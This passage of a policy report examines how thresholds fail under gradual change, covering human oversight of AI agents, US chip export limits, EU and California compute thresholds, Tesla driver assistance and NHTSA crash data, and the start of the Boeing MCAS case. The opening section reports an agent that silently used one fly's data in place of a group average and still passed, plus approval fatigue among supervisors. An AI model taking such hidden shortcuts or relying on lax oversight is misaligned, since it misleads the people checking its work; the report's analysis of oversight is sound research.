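Some of the increase may also come from how interventions are counted, since a user with the prompts on can stop an action by refusing it, while a user with the prompts off has to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that the figure could also rise because experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more input from anyone. Among customers' agents, however, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some sign of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

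How well a person can supervise an agent by watching and interrupting it depends on what they can see. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They distinguish three ways to supervise an agent: setting its limits and instructions beforehand, monitoring it as it works, and auditing the results afterwards. They argue that each method works, and the person can intervene in time, only if that person knows what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and has real control over it. Companies mostly supply the control, through stop buttons and approval prompts, because these are much easier to build than a readable account of what an agent has done.

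One of the laboratory's tasks was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. A less typical fly might have produced a wrong answer. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps, and a user watching for trouble would have had no reason to interrupt.

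Reviewing agents' steps afterward is also slow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling more than 7,000 words, to answer a simple geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. In the developer survey, only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

The fieldwork describes people whose job was to find agents' mistakes, so ordinary users probably find fewer. However, it gives no rates. It also isn't independent of the paper by Mitchell and colleagues on approval fatigue, because Passi is an author of both. Both reach the same conclusion as the Wharton model, that a more reliable agent is harder to supervise.

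Software is also well suited to light supervision, because developers can run a program to see whether it works and can usually restore an earlier version if it doesn't. Nearly half of the customers' agent actions in the February study were software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. In law, medicine or insurance, checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it, so people might hand over work more slowly, or they might hand it over just as fast and catch fewer mistakes. Their skills could also fade, as some evidence on pilots and doctors suggests, which would make them worse at judging when to interrupt an agent.

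Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells autonomous agents, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the evidence mostly supports it. Such a rule would be easy to write and verify, but if people behaved like the paid testers, it would stop about one dangerous command in seven. Regulators could instead require companies to plant test errors and report how many their staff catch, which would measure how well staff check, not just whether someone is assigned to do it.

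## Compute thresholds in chip export controls and AI law

US export controls on AI chips show in unusual detail how companies respond to a compute threshold. The government publishes each limit as a number and chip makers publish the speeds of their products, so anyone can compare the two. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, has also rewritten the limits several times since 2022, often because somebody had found a way to stay below them.

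### The limits of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China any chip that met two conditions, and BIS would normally refuse the licence.

One condition was a processing score of at least 4,800, which an exporter works out from the chip's top speed and the length of the numbers it handles:

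Processing score = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A chip scores 4,800 if it does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The other condition was an interconnect speed (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips) of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave the chips idle.

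Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of exactly 600 GB/s. The newer H100 was well over both limits. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering either figure, and it lowered the interconnect speed. About a month later it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had an interconnect speed of 400 GB/s. In 2023 it added the H800, which had the same interconnect speed as the A800 but the H100's full processing score of 15,832. Chinese companies could therefore legally buy a chip more than three times as fast as the A100, which BIS had just blocked.

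The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that four Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. The slower connection was a handicap in large training runs, but engineers could partly work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, it set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication and limited how many machines each piece of data had to visit, though some of this would have been worth doing on any chip.

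### Performance density and the H20

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China to get around the interconnect condition. In October 2023 BIS dropped that condition, kept the figure of 4,800 and renamed the score total processing performance (TPP).

A manufacturer could easily have evaded a limit on TPP alone by replacing one big chip with several small ones, each below 4,800, and selling the customer the whole set. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore added a second measure, which it said was meant to "preempt future workarounds". The law firm Baker McKenzie says the measure targets buyers who use many smaller chips in place of a restricted one.

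Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres, giving it a density of 19.4. A chip a quarter of the size with the same design would have a TPP of only 3,958 but the same density. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a data-centre chip with at least 1,600 TPP and a density of at least 5.92 needs a licence, as does one with 4,800 TPP or more. The rule also created a lower band for weaker data-centre chips, starting at 2,400 TPP for those with a density of at least 1.6 and at 1,600 TPP for those with a density of at least 3.2. Companies could export these to China if they notified BIS first and it didn't object within 25 days.

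The density measure applies only to chips that reach a minimum performance score. A chip with a tenth of an H100's performance would score 1,583, too low to be covered at any density, though connecting many such chips would be slow and expensive.

Nvidia instead made a large chip with lower performance. The H20 has the same area as an H100 but only 2,368 TPP, giving it a density of 2.9. Its TPP was 1.3% below the limit of 2,400 and its density was about 9% below the limit of 3.2, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence or notification. The table compares the chips using Nvidia's published speeds and the chips' areas.

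| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Density | Memory speed (GB/s) | Limit it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2,000 | None |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2,000 | Interconnect of 600 (2022) |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 3,350 | None |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Interconnect of 600 (2022) |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 | TPP of 2,400 and density of 3.2 (2023) |

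Nvidia did much the same with gaming cards. BIS exempted these cards if they scored below 4,800 TPP and the maker didn't design or market them for data centres. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300, so the company made a version for China that scored about 4,700.

The H20 does 15% as many calculations per second as the H100, which makes it much worse for training. But with the interconnect condition gone, Nvidia could give it a fast connection again, and its memory is faster than the H100's. Faster memory helps with running a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory to write each word or part of a word for a single user, and this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them at most 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 was slightly better than the H100 for this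 kind of work.

The 2023 limits restricted training, as BIS intended. They were much less useful for limiting how much people in China could use AI, because they weren't based on memory speed, which use largely depends on. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20 too, citing its memory and interconnect speeds, but it agreed that summer to let sales resume.

### Counting totals as well as chips

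These limits apply to each chip, however many a customer buys. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2024 that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s to China that year. A million H20s have a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion, roughly equal to that of 150,000 H100s. Connecting so many weak chips is inefficient, so they couldn't train a model as well as 150,000 H100s could, but they could run models that answer a very large number of questions.

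In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide rule that would have counted total TPP, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It gave most countries a fixed allocation of TPP, according to a BIS page. The standard allocation was 790 million for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Close allies had no ceiling, but some of their larger buyers had to promise not to pass chips on. If an order's cumulative TPP exceeded 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive that promise before the first shipment, according to JD Supra.

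The rule also had an exception for small purchases, which let a buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* notes that the limit covered a buyer's purchases from all exporters combined, so a company couldn't avoid it by splitting its order among suppliers. But these purchases didn't count towards a country's allocation, so 30 companies each buying the maximum could have imported 807 million TPP in a year, more than the country's whole allocation for three years.

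Smaller purchases are also harder to trace. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese universities, research institutes and military bodies had bought small batches of banned Nvidia chips over the previous year. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, later estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Outsiders therefore can't estimate the total to within a factor of ten, even though the chips are physical products that come mainly from one company.

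Industry and several US allies protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, probably in large part because a worldwide total burdens many more people than a limit on a few chips does. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it only in November 2026 and confirms that BIS never enforced it, so nobody knows whether the counting would have worked.

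The US government has since returned to limits on total performance, in a narrower form. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider applications to sell China chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, which it had normally refused. Nvidia's H200 falls within these limits, with a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the 2022 limit. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists AMD's MI325X at 20,800, just under the new limit.

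The Bureau of Industry and Security named both chips as examples, so it seems to have drawn this line around existing products. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), chips qualify only if they were already on sale in the US when the rule appeared, and an independent laboratory has to test samples before export. The sale-date requirement looks like a sensible way to stop companies from designing chips to fit just under a limit, as Nvidia did with the H20, since a new chip would not qualify.

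The same rule limits cumulative shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number shipped to US customers, so the ceiling rises with American demand. If US customers had received a million H200s, China could get 500,000, which would be ten times the TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical country over three years. An exporter with two eligible products would have a separate ceiling for each.

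### Renting chips abroad

In October 2023 BIS extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, to stop them from setting up data centres and training their models in other countries, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). But a company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could still use one without importing it, by renting time on somebody else's, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

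The Wall Street Journal described one such case in June 2025. Four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data for a model, and their employer rented about 300 servers there. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips each. No exporter had shipped the company any chips, but if the chips in the servers were H100s, it had access to about 38 million TPP.

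On November 19, 2026, four years after the first limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought large rentals of computing power under its controls. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the growth of cloud computing had made it increasingly possible to get around limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H200s, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The exporter also needs a licence to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a US company.

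The 12 million figure is equivalent to 750,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Large training runs often achieve about 40% of the rated speed, and at that rate a customer would need just over a year to reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for the most capable models. A customer who rents less computing power than this can still do a great deal, but would struggle to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

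This rule handles gradual growth better than the earlier ones because it applies to the total that a data centre provides, including through linked data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, it also applies when the use changes after export. A Malaysian data centre that took on a few more Chinese customers every month would therefore need a licence once it passed the limit, even if none of the contracts was large. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until the middle of February 2027, to get a licence.

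Operators can still find ways to stay below the threshold. BIS exempted systems that recommend products or posts to users. It also counts sites as linked only if they share work and data as a unified whole. An operator would have to link its sites to train one model across them, so the definition probably covers the most worrying use. Running a finished model for customers doesn't require links, and an operator could spread that work over separate sites with 11 million TPP each. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster was advising operators to consider whether to keep computing for Chinese customers separate from the rest. Such legal advice is ordinary, but companies start to fit their business to a new limit by following it.

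### What the controls cost Chinese developers

An export control can still have an effect when companies find a way around it. Nvidia's Chinese customers got worse chips than they would otherwise have bought, and the H20 was much worse for training. It takes about 6,700 H20s to do as much arithmetic per second as 1,000 H100s. An H20 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, so the H20s would use almost four times as much electricity, before counting the extra servers and cables.

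Chinese developers have also complained about the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. This is fairly good evidence that the controls have an effect, since DeepSeek had little to gain from making the American policy look effective. Developers would also have little reason to fly hard drives to Malaysia if they could get the same chips at home.

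It is much less clear how much the controls slowed Chinese AI overall, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. DeepSeek's V3 did about as well as leading American models of the time on many tests, despite the H800's slower connection. The shortage may even have pushed its engineers to become more efficient. The controls may also help China's own chip makers by removing their strongest competitor. One member of Congress passed on this warning from a constituent after the 2022 rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about putting US companies at a disadvantage. Still, the limits very likely raised costs, and a rule that makes something slower and more expensive can be worth having even if it doesn't prevent it entirely.

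### Why chips are only a partial analogy

The chip rules are evidence that companies will design products to fit just under a published limit, and that products individually under the limit can add up to a large total. They are not evidence of creeping delegation, because TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, not who makes the decisions. A data centre full of H20s has the same score whether it recommends videos or decides insurance claims, and whether or not anyone checks the results.

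Nvidia also knew the limit and designed its chips to stay below it. An insurer that gradually hands its claims to an AI system, or a programmer who clicks "don't ask again", can stay below a limit without having heard of it. Nvidia's customers gave up interconnect speed or most of the processing power to get chips below the limit, but the insurer gives up very little by splitting one large handover into ten small ones. So a limit on each step would probably restrain delegation less than the chip limits restrained Nvidia.

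BIS took about a year to respond to the A800, even though the chip's interconnect speed was public. It took three more years to cover rented chips, which were harder to see. Companies don't publish comparable information about how carefully their staff read what an AI system gives them.

### Training thresholds and later changes to a model

The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for its top tier at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Both count cumulative compute. The EU includes the main training run, the generation of artificial training data and any fine-tuning before release. SB 53 counts the original run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Under SB 53, a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning crosses the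 threshold, although neither step does so alone.

This works well when one company does all the training, but many companies modify models made by others. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, such a company takes on the duties of a model provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't determine or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model in the top tier, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

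Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The modification threshold is a third of that, or 10^25 FLOP. Three other companies then modify the model one after another, each using 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Together they add 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be enough to put a new model in the EU's top tier, but each company stays below the modification threshold. The Commission describes the criterion as indicative, so it could make an exception in a case like this, but only if it noticed the case.

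SB 53, which has no one-third test, counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself uses, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations of compute. The law therefore doesn't cover a small company that fine-tunes a very large model, or any company in a chain of small companies that fine-tune it in turn.

This makes sense because most fine-tuning is small, the duties that come with a top-tier model would overwhelm most of the companies that do it, and the original developer keeps its own duties. But compute doesn't reliably indicate how much a modification matters. Fine-tuning that uses little compute can remove a model's safeguards, and connecting a model to a company's payment system requires no training.

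Compute is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, yet the model was competitive with some of the best of 2024. That figure comes from the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter (a learned number the model uses for a given word) for each word or part of a word in the training data. California's law provides for this problem by requiring a state agency to recommend every year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

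Neither threshold counts the compute used when people run a model. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each word or part of a word, compared with six in training. Once users have put three times as much text through a model as its developer trained it on, they have used about as much compute as training did. A popular model can reach that point in months.

### Counting business users

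The Commission considers use when deciding whether to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. Most of the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results, but two concern its reach. One is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure. The other is the model's impact on the EU market, which officials presume to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

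This usage threshold could cover a cheap model that thousands of companies have adopted without much notice. Coverage isn't automatic, though, because passing 10,000 business users creates a presumption only about the model's reach.

The number of business users, like the number of individual users, doesn't measure how much anyone relies on the model. The insurer that went from 1,000 automated claims a month to 20,000 would have counted as one business user the whole time. The count would also stay at 10,000 if the 10,000 companies that already have access each handed over a little more work every month.

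A better measure would count the actions the model takes without anyone's confirmation and record how often the companies using it check the results. Anthropic has published some such figures for its coding agent, so at least some of this information can be collected. The Commission would need similar figures from insurers, banks and hospitals, which have much less reason to collect them and may not want to share them.

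## Driver assistance that stays below the self-driving line

Cars are one of the few products for which a regulator collects data on automation below its main threshold. The threshold comes from SAE International, an engineering society that sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drives |
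| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in whenever necessary |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions and stops safely if something fails | Nothing, under those conditions |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, counts Level 2 as driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

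The levels depend on how the maker divides the work between the driver and the car, not on how well the car drives. A car that can cross a city without a mistake is still Level 2 if the driver has to keep watching, while a Level 3 car might drive itself only in slow traffic on certain highways. The maker therefore has a lot of influence over which level its product falls under, and the line between Levels 2 and 3 is not a threshold of capability or usage.

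### What changes at Level 3 in California

Most of California's self-driving rules apply from Level 3 upwards. State law doesn't count a car as an autonomous vehicle if a person has to control or monitor it. A company whose car does count needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test it on public roads, another to test it with nobody at the wheel, and a third to offer it to the public. The company also has to report collisions during testing and show that it can pay $5 million in damages. For years, companies also had to report each time a test driver took over from the system.

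A Level 2 system needs none of these permits. Its maker can send a new version to customers' cars overnight.

Tesla has added to its cars' abilities in this way for more than a decade. In October 2015 an update let them steer within a lane and change lanes when the driver used the indicator. In 2018 the software began to suggest lane changes and take highway exits, and in 2019 drivers could let it change lanes without having to confirm each change. In 2020 the cars began to stop for traffic lights, and Tesla gave a few customers a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) that could handle city streets. By the end of 2022 anyone in North America who had bought FSD could use it. Tesla classed all these features as Level 2.

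Some Tesla owners now use FSD for 95% of their trips while remaining legally in control, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). These owners are probably not typical, but they have handed over nearly all their driving without the car ever counting as self-driving, which would have required a permit.

### The Autopilot investigation

Autopilot is Tesla's simpler system, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one in front. NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation without identifying a defect trend, and noted that Tesla had begun to disable Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver ignored warnings. The agency opened another investigation in 2021 after Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022.

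NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the case in April 2024, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It set aside 489, mostly because there was too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The other 467 fell into three groups.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
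| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |

The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. The full set of 956 contained 29 fatal crashes, but NHTSA excluded some of them, so not all 29 can be blamed on Autopilot.

Many of the drivers had plenty of time to react. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where the agency could determine this, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. A car at 70 miles per hour travels more than 150 metres in five seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with usable records, drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

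These drivers had also satisfied Tesla's own checks on their attention. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with very capable software, and that drivers' misuse of it was foreseeable. It called Tesla an industry outlier. When a driver nudged the wheel, other makers' steering assistance paused and then resumed, while Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. This may have discouraged drivers from touching the wheel.

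NHTSA studied crashes, so its figures leave out drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time, and they can't show what share of all Autopilot drivers had stopped paying attention. But Level 2 assumes that a person is supervising the car, and drivers were often not doing so in the hundreds of crashes NHTSA examined.

### A recall that reached almost every car

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled all two million or so of its US cars with Autopilot. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis, Electrek (2024) reported, but it agreed to add warnings and alerts through a software update. The update had five parts:

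1. An option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this option on, a driver who overrides the steering also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably.
2. Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
3. Closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on.
4. A one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings.
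5. Larger alerts, placed higher on the screen in two of the models.

By the end of 2025, Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it measures only whether cars have the software, not whether drivers watch the road.

The day NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation, it opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three types in cars that already had the update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) reports that the agency's testers covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began. The single-pull option was off by default in existing cars, and drivers could turn it on or off while moving. Tesla had also since changed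 the sensitivity of the extra monitoring from the third part, which raises the possibility that a company could loosen a safety remedy a little at a time.

Twenty crashes in about four months is a much slower pace than the 216 crashes of these types that NHTSA counted in roughly the year to August 2023. The recall may well have helped, but some owners installed the update weeks after its release, crash reports can arrive late, and the agency's count was preliminary. The inquiry still appears to be open.

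### Crash reports from below the line

NHTSA could find these patterns partly because it had stopped using the SAE line to decide which crashes it heard about. Its Standing General Order of June 2021 required named companies to report certain crashes involving either automated driving or Level 2 assistance (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles*, 2021). Before that, the agency had few timely sources, and what it learned varied by manufacturer.

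The order has made far more crashes visible. In its Autopilot analysis, NHTSA included 446 crashes from the 56 months to August 2022, or about eight a month, and then 510 from a single year of reports under the order, or more than 40 a month. The comparison is rough because part of the increase must come from more Teslas on the road, and the order was already in force for about the last year of the first period.

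A company now has to report a Level 2 crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Levels 3 to 5, the company also has to report crashes after which a vehicle needs towing, and many that cause only property damage. NHTSA now requires crash reports on both sides of the SAE line between Levels 2 and 3, but for more kinds of crashes above it.

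NHTSA amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2025 version allows five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, requires fewer repeat reports and no longer covers Level 2 crashes that led only to a tow. In May 2026 the agency rejected a suggestion to drop Level 2 altogether, explaining in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that these reports had informed numerous investigations. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would answer a reasonable objection from industry. Roughly half of new vehicles in model year 2025 offered Level 2 assistance, and a reporting duty that covers most of the market should probably go through the normal rulemaking process.

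### Full Self-Driving and the Californian case

Much of the evidence about FSD comes from the same reports. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into how the system performs in poor visibility, such as sun glare or dust. It upgraded the investigation in March 2026, by which time the case covered 3.2 million cars, nine crashes and one death, with six more incidents under review. FSD relies on cameras alone. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to detect that the cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only just before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

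Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA seven months after it happened and began work on a better detection system the day after the report. According to Tesla's analysis, the improved version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

A second investigation, from October 2025, concerns traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of them, cars ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Electrek noted that by March 2026 NHTSA had three FSD cases open at once, including an inquiry into Tesla's crash reporting.

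Not every case has gone against Tesla. NHTSA investigated a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, found about 100 low-speed crashes and no injuries, and closed the investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

In December 2025, the California DMV decided that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its advertising was misleading, according to the department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla did what the department required and kept its licences, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*.

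That case took more than three years from the DMV's formal accusation to its decision, including a five-day hearing. By contrast, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* notes that such drastic action is rare. The two disputes concerned different things, but comparing them shows how useful a permit is to a regulator. The DMV could withdraw Cruise's permission to operate, whereas Tesla had never needed permission for FSD.

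### What crash counts leave out

Tesla's driver assistance was involved in a monthly record of 236 reported crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on further federal filings.

It is impossible to tell from these numbers whether the systems are getting more dangerous, because the order doesn't require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars are driven. The same doubling in reported crashes would mean the crash rate had fallen by a third if miles driven with the system had tripled, but that it had doubled if the miles had stayed the same.

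Carmakers also differ in how many crashes they learn about. Tesla's cars send it data after many serious crashes, while most other makers rely on customer complaints, so Tesla's record may look worse partly because it learns of more crashes. Even Tesla learns mainly of crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Tesla has blamed a data problem for a batch of late reports, which NHTSA (2025) decided to audit.

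A driver-assistance system can also be on during a crash it didn't cause. Federal investigators found that the driver in one fatal Texas crash had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The public often can't check the cause of a crash, because companies may ask NHTSA to keep their account of it confidential. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons two of its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes before fatal crashes.

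Tesla responds that FSD makes driving much safer. Its finance chief has reportedly called a car using FSD ten times safer than one driven by a person, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has shown a chart with a claimed 85% reduction in crashes. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators drew on a Reuters investigation to criticize these figures. Tesla had compared its airbag crashes with a national count of crashes that required a tow, which is a broader category. It had also compared its fairly new cars with a much older national fleet, and it counted a crash only if FSD had been on in the five seconds beforehand, rather than the 30 seconds beforehand. All of these choices would tend to make FSD look safer. They show that nobody outside Tesla can say how much safer FSD is than an ordinary driver, if it is safer at all, but they don't show that it is more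 dangerous.

Mileage data would help regulators track creeping delegation as well as crash rates. If the average owner used FSD for 20% of their miles one year and 60% the next, a regulator could see drivers handing over more of the driving before this caused any crashes. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly miles with FSD on and off (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). It had already asked for weekly miles and counts of warnings to drivers in its recall inquiry. But it asked only after crashes and complaints had led it to open an investigation. The Standing General Order, which provides data routinely, is a lagging indicator because a driver who has stopped watching appears in it only after a serious crash.

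### Does the driver's duty justify the line?

Tesla says FSD needs a fully attentive driver at all times, and NHTSA agrees that the driver of a Level 2 car remains fully responsible for it. There is a good case for building the rules around that duty, because someone is always answerable for the car and ready to take over. A driverless car lacks that backup, so it makes sense to ask more of it. Moving FSD up a level because it had become more capable could also backfire, since drivers are allowed to look away at Level 3. Level 2 is the right classification if the system still makes mistakes that only a person can catch.

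A legal duty settles who is responsible after a crash but does little to keep drivers watching the road beforehand. A driver who has had 500 uneventful trips will find it hard to stay alert on the next one, for much the same reasons that programmers approve a coding agent's requests without reading them. Even an alert driver may not always have a fair chance to intervene. In some incidents reported to NHTSA, FSD seems to have moved into an oncoming lane with little warning or time to react.

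The line also gives makers a reason to stay at Level 2 for as long as they can, because they avoid the permits and the driver keeps most of the legal responsibility. A better rule might keep the duty on the driver but require the maker to show, with data from cars in use, that drivers can perform it and usually do.

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which can't be Level 2 because it has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The audit concerns how Tesla certified a car without the usual controls, so the SAE level didn't trigger it directly. But removing the steering wheel was an obvious change that drew immediate federal review, while FSD reached more than three million cars through updates that Tesla could release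 without asking for approval.

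## Boeing's MCAS and changes inside a certified aircraft

An aircraft maker needs a regulator's approval before it can send new flight software to its customers, whereas Tesla can send updates overnight. In the US, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which nonetheless approved the Boeing 737 MAX with software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor.

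On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for the problem but let the aircraft keep flying. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157 more, bringing the total to 346. Three days later the FAA grounded the 737 MAX.

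The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had expanded it in steps during development without redoing the safety assessment, so the case is a fairly good test of whether reviewers who assess changes one at a time can miss their combined effect.

### Amending a certificate from 1967

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. For a new version, the manufacturer can apply to amend the existing certificate instead of getting a new one. The 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of a design first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

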